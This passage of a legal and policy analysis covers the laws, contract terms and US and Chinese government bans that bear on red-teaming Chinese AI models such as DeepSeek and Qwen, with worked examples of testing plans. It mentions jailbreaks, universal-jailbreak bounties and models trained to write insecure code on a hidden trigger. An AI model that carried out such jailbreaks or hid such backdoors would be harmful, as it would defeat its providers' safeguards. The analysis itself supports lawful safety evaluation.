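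The provisions clearly bind people working in China. Article 2 is ambiguous about people abroad because it covers product makers and network operators "within" China but doesn't clearly repeat that limit for people who find or publish vulnerabilities. The Cybersecurity Law reaches further, and since January 2026 has allowed China to hold foreigners liable for activities abroad that endanger its network security, and to freeze assets in serious cases. The earlier text covered only harm to critical infrastructure.

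A Chinese co-author faces more legal risk than a tester in London. Suppose a researcher in Shanghai finds a serious flaw in a DeepSeek service during a joint project with a British university. The researcher can tell DeepSeek, but sending the unpublished details to the British partner could break Article 9. The team should agree before the work begins who will look for flaws and where to keep the details. It should also expect the ministry to learn of any qualifying flaw that it reports to DeepSeek.

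There is no well-known case against an AI model tester under these rules. The best-known enforcement case involves Alibaba Cloud. One of its engineers found the Log4Shell flaw in 2021 and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American body that maintains the affected software. The industry ministry then suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry. The episode gave Chinese providers good reason to involve the government early when someone reports a flaw.

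### The Counter-Espionage Law

The revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect on 1 July 2023. It widened the definition of espionage, which already covered obtaining state secrets and intelligence, to include obtaining other documents, data or materials "related to national security and interests". It also covers cyberattacks by spy organisations on state bodies and critical infrastructure. The law does not define national security and interests precisely, so a tester can't tell exactly what it prohibits.

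This law is unlikely to cover ordinary answers from a commercial chatbot, because the company sells them to anyone who pays. It would be much riskier to try to extract confidential training data or a government customer's instructions, or to pay an employee for internal test results.

The law applies to foreigners abroad as well as people in China, but China can only detain people it can reach. The practical risk is small for a researcher in Toronto with no plans to visit China, and greater for one who has family there or attends conferences there. Staff of government institutes should take legal advice before travelling to China, particularly if their institute works with intelligence agencies.

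Chinese courts have convicted foreign businesspeople of espionage. In July 2025 a Beijing court sentenced an employee of the Japanese drugmaker Astellas to three and a half years in prison. No publicly known espionage case concerns testing an AI model, but China holds many espionage trials in secret, so the lack of public cases is only moderately reassuring.

### American terms and the safe-harbour proposals

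American providers have similar contract rules. OpenAI's *Business Terms* forbid business customers from bypassing its "protective measures or safety mitigations" or getting around its rate limits. They also ban attacks meant to extract the model. A university that jailbreaks ChatGPT therefore has much the same contractual problem as one that jailbreaks Kimi.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that such terms discourage independent research and proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, for example by having universities vet researchers in advance or by giving suspended researchers a fair appeal. The technical safe harbour matters more for most academic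 work, because a closed account ends the test even if nobody sues.

Advance vetting answers much of the objection that criminals would claim to be researchers, though it favours people at well-known institutions. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) broadened the plan to include standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes at the companies, and a centre to pass reports to every developer affected by the same problem.

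Companies and governments have adopted parts of this. OpenAI widened its safe harbour after seeing an early draft of the 2024 paper, although Longpre and colleagues thought its scope was still ambiguous. In August 2024, Anthropic offered invited testers up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak (one that works across many subjects). HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for reported flaws, published a standard safe-harbour statement for AI research in January 2026, but each company decides whether to adopt it.

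The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed commitment. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their riskiest models. They also agree not to sue those evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as not disrupting the service. The code is voluntary, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

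Chinese providers' contracts therefore don't make hostile testing uniquely risky, but Chinese law does to some extent. American testers can also face computer-crime charges, but since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy may not cover every test of a model's behaviour. China appears to have no comparable public policy, and it has a very broad espionage law as well as the rule against sending vulnerability information abroad.

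### Researcher access at Chinese companies

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent run security response centres that reward people who report software flaws, and the 2021 vulnerability provisions encourage such schemes. A tester can use them to report, for example, that one customer can see another's data. The schemes need not accept reports about harmful answers, so a tester who finds that a model gives advice on poisoning people may have nowhere to report it.

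No major Chinese developer appears to have a standing programme that both permits foreign researchers to send hostile prompts and protects them from suspension. A reward scheme can substitute only if its rules cover the model and the kind of test the researcher plans. Testers should check this before they start, because a report can also be a written admission that they broke the terms.

Alibaba's QwenCloud contract refers to customers asking the company to change the threshold at which its filters detect prohibited content, so Alibaba apparently considers such requests. A team could run its test with the normal filters and then, if Alibaba agreed, again with looser ones. Comparing the results would help show how many refusals came from the filters and how many from the model.

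### Example: 2,000 harmful requests to Qwen4-Max

Suppose a team at a British university wants to send 2,000 harmful requests to Qwen4-Max and publish the percentage it refuses. Cost would not be an obstacle. If requests average 100 tokens and answers 500, the test would cost about $5 at QwenCloud's prices, although long reasoning before each answer would add to that.

If QwenCloud will sell the team the model, the contract will be with Alibaba's London company. The clause on prohibited content matters most because it covers what customers submit. Requests about weapons could fall under its public security category, and prompts that contain working malware would break a separate part of the clause. The team can reduce the risk by describing malware instead of attaching it, and by leaving out jailbreaks, which would give Alibaba less reason to accuse the team of circumventing controls. The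 published result would then be the refusal rate for plain requests, which may be much higher than the rate with jailbreaks.

The team should ask Alibaba for permission before sending anything. The contract gives an email address for Alibaba Cloud's legal department and the London company's postal address for formal notices. A useful request would include the account name, test dates, number of prompts and categories of harm. The team should ask Alibaba to confirm in writing that the test is allowed, that Alibaba will not suspend the account for the listed prompts, and that the team may publish the results. The university's ethics board and lawyers also need to approve the plan, but they cannot waive Alibaba's terms.

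The same team could write to the contact address in DeepSeek's API terms and cite the clause that allows academic research. It would have to label any quoted answers as AI-generated and leave out the harmful ones. It should ask Moonshot for written permission that covers both automated querying and adversarial prompts. Permission from a sales representative at either company may not be enough, since the staff who suspend accounts may never see it.

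If Alibaba doesn't reply, the team does not have permission. It could test an open model instead, or ask the university's lawyers whether to proceed with plain requests and accept the risk of breaching the terms. If it goes ahead, it should send the requests in random order. An 80% refusal rate from a full run would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. If Alibaba closed the account after 700 requests, the team would still have a random sample, with a margin of about 3 points, provided the filters had not changed during the test. The team should report why the test stopped and not start again under a false name.

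## US bans that bind federal staff, and their exceptions for testing

US federal employees may need government permission to test a Chinese model, even if the provider would sell them access. The bans apply to government agencies and their computers, and most are about DeepSeek. An analyst at a civilian agency such as CAISI now needs an exception to use DeepSeek's models, but the civilian bans don't name Alibaba's Qwen4-Max or ByteDance's Seed 2.1.

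### Device bans in early 2025

Agencies began banning DeepSeek within days of its chatbot becoming popular in January 2025. The US Navy told its personnel to "refrain from downloading, installing, or using the DeepSeek model in any capacity", as quoted in Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). On 31 January, NASA's chief AI officer prohibited staff from using DeepSeek with NASA's data or on government devices and networks. Around the same time, the chief administrative officer of the House of Representatives told congressional offices not to install it.

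The Navy's instruction covers the model itself, so downloading the weights would violate it. NASA's covers the agency's data, devices and networks, which seems to leave employees free to try the chatbot at home on their own computers.

The ban closest to CAISI came from its parent agency, the Commerce Department. Reuters reported in March 2025 that several Commerce bureaus had told staff not to open DeepSeek's apps or websites on government devices. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, reports that the department later confirmed to the news site FedScoop that it had blocked DeepSeek, and describes such blocks as made at each agency's discretion.

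The Commerce Department's reported device ban did not stop its own testers at CAISI, who published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, about six months later. Commerce probably made an exception, which an agency can do by internal memo if it issued the ban that way. CAISI may also have run the tests on equipment that the ban did not cover.

### The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026

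Congress put restrictions on DeepSeek into law in December 2025 through the annual defence authorisation act. Neither of the two relevant sections binds CAISI.

Section 1532 requires the Pentagon to keep "covered AI" off its systems and devices. The definition names AI from DeepSeek and from High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded DeepSeek. It also covers other developers based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and companies on certain US government blacklists, although the Pentagon appears to have more discretion over these other developers and companies than over DeepSeek. Qwen4-Max could therefore count as covered AI at the Pentagon, although the civilian bans don't name it.

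The Pentagon can waive the ban case by case for research and evaluation. Attacking a Chinese model to find its weaknesses fits those grounds, but a military team must still apply for a waiver, and the Pentagon can refuse.

Section 6604 concerns DeepSeek on intelligence agencies' national security systems, which are computer systems used for purposes such as intelligence work, military command and classified information. It resembles the 2022 law against TikTok on government devices, which allows exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research if the agency documents how it will limit the risk. Section 6604 appears to allow similar exceptions, so an intelligence agency could probably still study DeepSeek.

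A separate Senate bill, summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, would apply the same approach to executive agencies generally. It would give the White House budget office (OMB) 60 days to write standards for removing the DeepSeek application and any successor "application or service" by High Flyer or a company it owns. That wording fits the chatbot and the API much better than it fits model weights that an agency runs itself. The bill would matter less now than when senators introduced it, because the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since imposed a ban that covers most of the same agencies.

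### How a FASCSA order works

DHS used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which Congress passed so that the government could exclude a risky technology supplier from all agencies at once, without waiting for each one to discover the problem.

The process begins with the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency group chaired by an OMB official. The council studies a supplier and can recommend that agencies stop buying its products (exclusion), take out those they already have (removal), or both. It must notify the supplier, which then has 30 days to argue against the recommendation.

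The recommendation does not bind anyone by itself. It goes to three officials, each of whom decides for a different part of the government:

- the Secretary of Homeland Security, for civilian agencies
- the Secretary of Defense, for the Pentagon and most national security systems
- the Director of National Intelligence, for the intelligence agencies and systems holding the most tightly restricted intelligence

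A supplier that loses can ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

The act covers cloud services as well as equipment and software. An API is a cloud service, so DeepSeek's API would not be exempt just because agencies can use it without installing a program.

Commerce has a seat on the council, and the act specifically includes NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to. So NIST had a chance to raise the needs of model testers before the council made its recommendation. The council's discussions are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether NIST did.

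### What the DeepSeek order requires

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order, Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01. DHS published it on 20 October 2026 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, as document 2026-21447. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the wording and quotes the order at length.

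The order was nearly three months old by then. According to Bot Mutiny, the signed copy gives 24 July as its original release date. *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) also dates the order to July. Johnson dates Mullin's letter to 26 June, but the date printed on the order is better evidence.

Civilian agencies must exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from procurement, which includes taking them off approved-product lists and online marketplaces for government buyers. They must also remove from their systems any products made by DeepSeek or its affiliates and any third-party products built on DeepSeek's technology. Both duties took effect immediately, but an agency could ask for an exception instead of removing a product.

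The removal duty matters more to testers than the exclusion duty. DeepSeek's main models are open, so an agency can start using one without buying anything, and the exclusion duty might never apply. But a model on an agency computer is a DeepSeek product on the agency's system, so the removal duty would apply.

The order also appears to cover any copies CAISI may have kept of the models it evaluated in 2025. Without an exception, CAISI would have to delete them and could no longer rerun an old test to check a disputed result or compare an old model with a new one.

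The order does not apply to national security systems or to systems holding the most tightly restricted intelligence, because FASCSA gives authority over those systems to the Pentagon and the intelligence director rather than DHS. Moving the work to a classified computer at the Pentagon or an intelligence agency would not help a CAISI analyst, because section 1532 or section 6604 would then probably apply.

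Until they have removed DeepSeek completely, agencies "are encouraged", but not required, to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, keep better logs and flag unusual activity. An agency that wants an exception would benefit from taking these steps, because they show that it can limit the risk.

The order does not stop private companies or individuals in the United States from using DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports. Companies that work for the government may have separate duties.

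### "Developed using DeepSeek implementations"

The removal duty also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". DHS does not appear to define this phrase, which could mean several things.

It most clearly covers an American company's product that runs on a DeepSeek model. If a US cloud provider hosts DeepSeek's weights and sells access to them, an agency that buys the service is using DeepSeek under another company's name. The same is true of an app that sends its users' questions to DeepSeek's API.

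The order's coverage of modified models is less clear. In early 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to remove its political censorship and published the result as R1 1776. The order probably covers that model because it came directly from DeepSeek's weights. DeepSeek has also published smaller models, made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers. Those are DeepSeek products under any reading of the phrase, but other companies have also trained models on DeepSeek's answers, and not all of them disclose it.

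Read literally, the phrase could cover much more. Moonshot's 2025 model Kimi K2 has an architecture very close to that of DeepSeek-V3, and some of the code files published with Kimi K2 have "deepseek" in their names. A strict lawyer could call Kimi K2 a product developed using a DeepSeek implementation, although Moonshot trained the weights itself. Popular free software for running language models also contains code for DeepSeek's architecture. Many evaluators use that software to test models unrelated to DeepSeek, and DHS is very unlikely to have meant them to delete it.

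Agencies can't easily check for any of this. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, describes third-party products as a major tracking problem. A supplier may not know which model is in a component it bought, and software written with the help of a DeepSeek coding model looks like any other software.

The sensible reading is that the order covers products that contain or call a DeepSeek model, including modified versions. This reading would serve DHS's stated purpose without making agencies investigate the history of every program they own, but it is only an inference from that purpose. An evaluator whose tools or test models have some connection to DeepSeek should get a written answer from the agency's lawyers on whether the order covers them.

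### The 60-day window

An agency that wants an exception must send a written request to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, "within 60 days of the issuance of this Order", as Bot Mutiny quotes it. Sixty days from 24 July is 22 September, four weeks before DHS published the order on 20 October. Counting from publication would move the deadline to 19 December. It is unclear from the notice which date counts, but "issuance" probably means the July date.

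Johnson instead says that agencies must submit requests 60 days in advance, which would let an agency apply at any time if it planned two months ahead. The wording that Bot Mutiny quotes does not support this reading.

The early deadline may have been less unfair than it looks, because the order binds only agencies and DHS presumably sent it to them in July. Agencies that already used DeepSeek would then have had two months to apply before the ban became public.

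The deadline works badly for testing, however, because testers can't know in July what they will need to test in October. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 came out 25 days after the July count ended, so a request that named only the models available in the summer would not have covered it. CAISI would have needed an exception for DeepSeek's future models as well, and CISA might reasonably hesitate to approve software that doesn't exist yet.

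An agency that missed the deadline can still send CISA a request. The reported text doesn't appear to prohibit late requests, though it doesn't guarantee that CISA will consider them.

### How the exceptions compare

A request for an exception under the DHS order must include a "compelling justification" and describe any other measures the agency will take to reduce the risk. The order gives two examples of a justification: the effect on an agency's ability to carry out mission-critical functions, and the national interest. CISA, which is part of DHS, then approves or rejects the request in writing.

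Testing is not one of the examples, but they are only examples, and CAISI could use either of them. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary gave CAISI the job of assessing AI systems from adversary countries. In July the White House's AI Action Plan called for CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with the Communist Party's positions. CAISI can't do an important part of that work without running DeepSeek's models, so its mission-critical argument is about as strong as any civilian agency could make.

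The national-interest argument is less certain. The council's general regulations give national security reviews and investigations as examples of national-interest considerations, and assessing whether a model can help with cyberattacks sounds like such a review or investigation. But the officials who wrote the regulations were probably thinking of reviews of foreign investment and telecoms licences.

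Members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in June 2025. It would have the same security council list AI systems from foreign adversaries, and agencies would have to remove everything on the list. The bill would make things simpler for testers because it explicitly allows exceptions for research, evaluation and testing. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

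| Rule | Whom it binds | What it covers | Exception a tester could use | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency device bans, early 2025 | Staff of each agency | DeepSeek, usually on government devices and networks | Whatever the agency allows | The agency |
| Section 1532, December 2025 | The Pentagon | DeepSeek and High Flyer; to some extent other Chinese developers | Case-by-case waiver for research and evaluation | The Pentagon |
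| Section 6604, December 2025 | Intelligence agencies | DeepSeek on national security systems | Probably national security and security research | Intelligence officials |
| DHS order, July 2026 | Civilian agencies | DeepSeek, its affiliates and third-party products built on its technology | "Compelling justification", such as mission-critical need | CISA |
| No Adversarial AI Act (bill) | Executive agencies | Listed AI from foreign adversaries | Research, evaluation and testing | Head of the agency |

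A Pentagon tester has an easier case to make for an exception than a CAISI tester does, even though section 1532 covers more companies. The Pentagon team only has to show that it is doing research or evaluation, while CAISI has to persuade another department that its evaluation is important enough. CISA might approve such a request quickly, since its own staff study security risks, but CAISI can't plan a test on that assumption.

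The bill's exception would apply only to its own ban, so the DHS order would remain in force under FASCSA until DHS changed or withdrew it. To allow testing, Congress would have to state that the exception overrides existing orders, or DHS would have to add a testing exception to its order.

### The reasons for the ban, and China's objection

Most of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service. The company's servers are in China, where the state has broad powers to access private companies' systems. Mullin's order warns that prompts from government staff "could produce actionable intelligence on U.S. persons and/or government programs". It also says DeepSeek collects personal information when users create accounts, and cites research that found critical security flaws in the company's iPhone app.

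These are good reasons to keep officials from pasting government documents into DeepSeek's chatbot. A careful evaluator instead sends test questions, which are less sensitive but may still reveal what the government is worried about. The reasons hardly apply to a copy of the weights run on a computer with no internet connection, because neither the questions nor the answers reach DeepSeek.

DHS does give one reason that applies to the weights, saying the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". A weights file in a modern format can't run a program by itself, but the files that come with it sometimes include code. A developer could also train a model to behave badly in particular circumstances, for example by writing insecure software when a prompt mentions a certain customer. Nobody can rule that out by reading the weights. Testers have to run the model to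 look for it, so this concern also supports giving them an exception to the ban.

Johnson observes that some of Mullin's concerns about privacy and mass data collection could apply to other Chinese models and to American ones. Every hosted model receives the user's prompts. DeepSeek differs from American models in which government might obtain those prompts, and that concern applies equally to Alibaba's servers in Beijing. DHS may have started with DeepSeek because it is well known and American agencies were likely to have it. FASCSA orders also apply to named suppliers, so the government would have to repeat the procedure to ban Alibaba.

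In an advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI said that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted "billions of tokens" from leading American models to train their own. The DHS order does not rely on that accusation or cite the advisory. If DHS issued the order in July, the advisory had not yet been published.

China's Foreign Ministry objected the day after the order became public. Spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposes "overstretching" the concept of national security and politicising technology and trade, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). She also said China would protect its companies' legitimate rights.

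The objection is weak as applied to DeepSeek's hosted service, because governments commonly refuse to send official data to a rival state. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 for similar reasons. Mao's objection is stronger for the weights, which an agency could run in the United States without sending DeepSeek anything. The order apparently treats this almost exactly like using the company's app. DHS could defend the broad ban as easier to enforce, since ordinary staff are less likely to make mistakes with a rule that has no technical distinctions. That defence is reasonable for an agency's accounts department but poor for a laboratory that studies AI models.

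### Example: a CAISI analyst and three ways to run a test

Suppose an analyst at CAISI wants to give the same 500 cybersecurity tasks to DeepSeek's API, a DeepSeek model on CAISI's own hardware, and Qwen4-Max. The analyst uses ordinary government computers. CAISI is part of NIST, a civilian agency within the Commerce Department, so the DHS order binds it.

**DeepSeek's API.** The order clearly bars the analyst from using the API without an exception, because the API is a DeepSeek service and buying credit is procurement. Commerce's device ban may also still apply, so the analyst could need permission from both the department and CISA.

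Using a personal laptop at home would not solve the problem. Udinmwen notes that the order does not restrict personal use, but testing a model for CAISI is official work wherever the analyst does it. Testing at home would also put government test questions on a private account, outside the agency's security controls, and CAISI could hardly describe the method in a published report.

An exception for the API is the hardest to justify because every query goes to the Chinese servers that worry DHS. CAISI would have to explain why testing the published weights isn't enough. It could say it needs to study the filters that ordinary users encounter, or a model that DeepSeek offers through its API but whose weights it hasn't yet published. It could also offer to send only questions it wouldn't mind China seeing.

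The order bans DeepSeek products from agency systems, and the analyst should assume that this covers DeepSeek's weights on CAISI's hardware, because a DeepSeek model is most naturally a DeepSeek product. This is partly inference, since the quoted passages do not mention downloaded weights. Someone could argue that a free file under an open licence is not a supplier's product in the sense that procurement law intends, but that argument would be hard to win because DHS has warned about malware in "the models themselves".

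Renting an American cloud company's copy of the model wouldn't avoid the ban, since this is the clearest case of a third-party service built on DeepSeek's technology. The analyst needs an exception here too, but has a much better chance of getting one. CAISI could promise to scan the files first, run the model on isolated machines, log everything and delete the model afterwards. Those measures would address nearly every risk named in the order.

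CAISI may already have an exception, so the analyst should ask CAISI's lawyers before applying for one. If it does, the analyst needs to read the terms, because an exception for downloaded weights might not cover the API, and one for V4-Pro might not cover V4.1-Flash.

The DHS order does not name Alibaba, section 1532 binds the Pentagon, and section 6604 binds the intelligence agencies. None of these three rules therefore stops a CAISI analyst from querying Qwen4-Max, unless the model contains DeepSeek technology, and there is no particular reason to think it does.

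The analyst's permission to go ahead is only an inference. Commerce can block a website or a purchase at its discretion, as it did with DeepSeek in 2025. An official who has read the DHS order may well refuse to approve payments to Alibaba, since the concern about servers in China applies to Alibaba as well as DeepSeek. Because the absence of a ban isn't permission, the analyst should get written approval from Commerce's IT security and procurement staff.

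The same analysis mostly holds for ByteDance's Seed 2.1, but the 2022 TikTok law also needs checking. It covers TikTok and any "successor application or service" from ByteDance. A language model is not an obvious successor to a video app, so the law probably doesn't apply, though ByteDance's name alone may prompt a government lawyer to look more closely. If the lawyer decides it does apply, the law's exception for security research should help.

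The order is therefore strictest about the models that are technically easiest to test safely. Under it, CAISI needs an exception to run DeepSeek's weights on a sealed computer in Maryland, but not to send 500 questions about hacking to Alibaba in Beijing. If CISA refuses an exception, CAISI could still use results from a foreign partner such as UK AISI, which the DHS order does not bind. The order covers products on agency systems, and no sensible reading would count a table of test scores as a DeepSeek product.

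## Bans that reach contractors, universities and testers in other countries

A company that tests AI models for a US civilian agency is usually required by contract to follow the DHS ban on DeepSeek, but it can still test DeepSeek models for a private client. Most other bans are also limited to particular contracts, official devices or campus networks, and few stop anyone from buying API access with their own money.

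### The contract clause

Clause 52.204-30 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the US government's purchasing rulebook, applies FASCSA orders to contractors. *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023) bars a contractor from providing or using an excluded supplier's products "as part of the performance of the contract" unless the government has issued a waiver. Pentagon orders apply to Pentagon contracts by default, and DHS orders apply to all others. The DeepSeek order therefore applies to a firm that runs evaluations for CAISI, but not automatically to one that runs them for the Army.

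Contractors must search SAM.gov, the government's supplier register, for new orders at least every three months. If an order might affect them, they must make a "reasonable inquiry", which means checking the information they already have but doesn't require an audit. A contractor that finds it used a banned product in the work must report this within three business days, and has ten more to explain how it had tried to prevent the product's use.

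The ban also applies to subcontractors, although they don't have to repeat the search every three months. A university lab that writes test questions for CAISI's main contractor would have to keep DeepSeek out of that work. But the clause belongs in purchasing contracts, and federal grants fund much university research. A lab's grant terms probably won't include the clause, though the lab should check them.

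An order that comes out after the agency has invited bids binds the contractor only once the agency adds it to the contract. The revised rulebook, *FAR Overhaul*, gives agencies up to six months to do this after they decide it is necessary. Until then, the contractor must still report any use. Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington, describes such a report as informational but notes that the agency can also terminate the contract. A firm halfway through a DeepSeek evaluation might therefore be allowed to finish, but it would be unwise to continue without asking.

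Newer contracts may use a different clause number. DHS has used 52.240-91 in new contracts since 3 November 2025, according to Courtney's *FAR Class Deviation (Number 25-23) for FAR Part 40*. The ban is almost unchanged, but contractors now have 72 hours to report a problem. Rules proposed in June 2026 would put the security bans in one part of the FAR, according to Redstone GCI's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Changes Are Out for Public Comments* (2026).

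### What counts as "use"

Neither the act nor its regulations define what counts as use in the performance of a contract, according to National Law Review's *Order Up* (2025). Running DeepSeek's model for a CAISI evaluation clearly counts, but running it for a bank on equipment unrelated to federal work almost certainly doesn't.

The difficult cases are in between. An engineer might use a coding assistant built on DeepSeek to write the software that runs a federal test of another model. The agency never receives the assistant, but the engineer has used it to do the job, so a cautious firm would count this as use. The case is weaker for a DeepSeek tool that the firm's marketing team uses to write advertisements.

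The newer clause offers some evidence for a narrow reading. Its ban on certain Chinese telecoms equipment, including Huawei's, explicitly applies whether or not the contractor uses the equipment for federal work. The part on FASCSA orders has no such wording, although the government evidently knew how to write a company-wide ban.

The first FASCSA order shows that a ban can still be applied beyond its formal scope. In September 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis, a European cybersecurity company, without giving a public reason. The order covered intelligence agencies and systems holding the most tightly restricted intelligence. Three days later the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing agreements for the whole government, told the suppliers on its schedule contracts that the order would apply to them too. Inside Government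 Contracts found nothing in the rules to stop other agencies adopting an order in the same way.

The revised FAR tells agencies to apply all three types of FASCSA order to these shared agreements. An evaluation firm that sells its services through a GSA schedule could therefore be bound by the DHS ban on DeepSeek even when its customer is the Army.

Contractors may also learn of an order late. National Law Review notes that the Acronis order appears to have been active from 11 July 2025, more than two months before it was on SAM.gov. DHS also published its DeepSeek order late, in October, although the order was dated July. A firm that bid for federal work in September 2026 probably could not have found any public notice of the DeepSeek order.

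A contractor can ask for a waiver, but only the agency can submit the request to DHS, and it may prefer to hire a contractor that doesn't need one. A testing firm's best option is to get the agency to apply before the contract begins. Under the revised FAR, an agency can request a waiver for "a specific class of acquisitions", so CAISI could in principle request one for all its model evaluation contracts, which would be far more practical than a new request for every DeepSeek release.

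### The Pentagon's list and the Entity List

Two other US government lists name Chinese AI developers. Both sound like general blacklists, but neither stops an ordinary American from buying API access.

The first is the 1260H list, named after a section of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2021, which identifies companies that the Pentagon considers Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The Pentagon added Tencent in January 2025 and Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026. *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) explains that a listing imposes no formal sanctions. A listing does restrict Pentagon contracts with the company and, from 2027, Pentagon purchases of its products through third parties.

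Alibaba denies any military ties and sued in June to get off the list. US law bars the Pentagon from contracting with companies that share lobbyists with a listed company, and on 26 October a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction that stops the Pentagon from enforcing that rule over Alibaba's lobbyists. Alibaba had fired dozens of its Washington lobbyists after the listing, according to a source quoted by Baptista and Chen. It can now hire firms that also represent defence contractors, but it remains on the list while its main case continues.

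The Pentagon had already taken the same narrow view of an earlier court order, from 5 July. In *Class Deviation* (2026), a memo to its purchasing officials, the Pentagon suspended the lobbying rule for Alibaba but told them to treat it as a Chinese military company "for all other purposes".

Alibaba could still win. In August the biotech company WuXi AppTec got a preliminary injunction against its own listing, and an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider the drone maker DJI's case. So testers should check Alibaba's status again before relying on it.

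The second list is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports. Commerce added Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, and several of its subsidiaries in January 2025, saying they had helped China's military modernisation. Anyone sending a listed company goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence, which Commerce usually refuses.

Paying Zhipu for access to GLM is not an export under US export rules, but a tester may need a licence to send it prompts containing unpublished software or technical data that the rules cover. Ordinary questions and published material should be safe. A separate Singapore company operates the API, so an American tester also needs to know how the rules treat affiliates. In November 2025, Commerce suspended for one year a rule covering companies at least half owned by listed ones, so testers should check whether it is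 back in force.

As of June 2026, the US had not put DeepSeek on its trade blacklists, despite months of security reviews. More than 100 other companies that officials considered security risks had also not been listed, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). None of the major Chinese model developers appears to be on the Treasury's main sanctions list. A listing there would be much more serious for testers, because it bars Americans from nearly all dealings with the listed company.

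### Does the 1260H listing make Qwen "covered AI"?

Section 1532, the Pentagon's ban on covered AI, almost certainly applies to Alibaba's Qwen models when they are used in work under defence contracts. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, by the law firm Freshfields, says the ban extends to such work and gives several ways for a model to qualify as covered. One is that its developer is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and Alibaba is on that list. An October injunction doesn't change this, because it concerns only lobbyists.

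Qwen was probably covered AI even before Alibaba was listed, because the definition also includes developers that are based in China or subject to unmitigated Chinese ownership, control or influence. Alibaba has its headquarters in Hangzhou, but it could contest this because its parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. If Alibaba gets off the list, Qwen will probably still be covered.

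Zhipu meets the definition for a different reason, which is that it is on the Entity List. The definition includes companies on the government's Consolidated Screening List, and the Entity List is part of that list. The Entity List restricts exports to Zhipu and has no direct effect on buying GLM, but because of this definition it helps keep GLM out of Pentagon work.

The definition depends on who developed the model, so running the weights in-house wouldn't exempt a defence contractor from the ban. A contractor that wants to test Qwen3.8-Max on its own servers for the Air Force should first ask the Air Force to seek the research and evaluation waiver. Freshfields expects that contractors will have to certify compliance, and a false certification could lead to a case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover several times its losses.

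None of these bans applies to a company with no defence work. A software firm in Ohio, for example, can buy Qwen4-Max tokens if Alibaba will sell them.

### Public universities and state bans

State governments moved against DeepSeek faster than Congress did. Texas banned it from government devices on 31 January 2025, followed by New York on 10 February and Virginia on 11 February. The three bans affect universities differently.

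**Texas** has the broadest state ban. Governor Greg Abbott put DeepSeek on a list of prohibited technologies that already included TikTok. The state's security plan for them covers state devices, personal devices that employees use for state business, and state networks. Public universities had already blocked TikTok on campus Wi-Fi because of the plan. In January 2026 Abbott added more Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and several AI start-ups. A professor at the University of Texas may therefore be unable to test Alibaba's Qwen4-Max on university equipment, although no federal rule stops her.

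**New York** banned DeepSeek from devices and networks managed by the state's Office of Information Technology Services. The ban probably doesn't cover most campus computers at the State University of New York, which largely runs its own networks. A campus could still adopt the same rule.

**Virginia's** ban, an executive order by then-Governor Glenn Youngkin, covers state devices and state-run networks. It names DeepSeek but not Alibaba. Public universities are state institutions, so researchers there are safer assuming it applies to their laptops and the campus Wi-Fi until a university lawyer says otherwise.

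None of the three bans appears to explicitly exempt academic research. Texas comes closest, with a 2023 state law on prohibited apps that allows exceptions for law enforcement and for developing information security measures. The security plan also lets the head of an agency approve exceptions for a specific need. Testing whether a model helps hackers could plausibly count as security work, but testing its answers about Taiwan would be harder to justify that way.

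Academics who study social media sued Texas over its TikTok ban, arguing that it stopped public university staff from doing research and teaching. In December 2023 a federal judge upheld the ban as a reasonable restriction on state property, noting that professors could still use TikTok on personal devices that they kept separate from state networks. Personal devices are workable for research that involves watching videos, but poorly suited to a lab that needs to send 50,000 queries from a university server and store the results there.

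A public university that can't get an exception could ask a private university to run the tests. The private university would need to hold the account and use its own equipment, and the paper should say what each university did. The public university's lawyers should approve the arrangement, because an employee who directs the tests remotely may still be using the banned product for state business.

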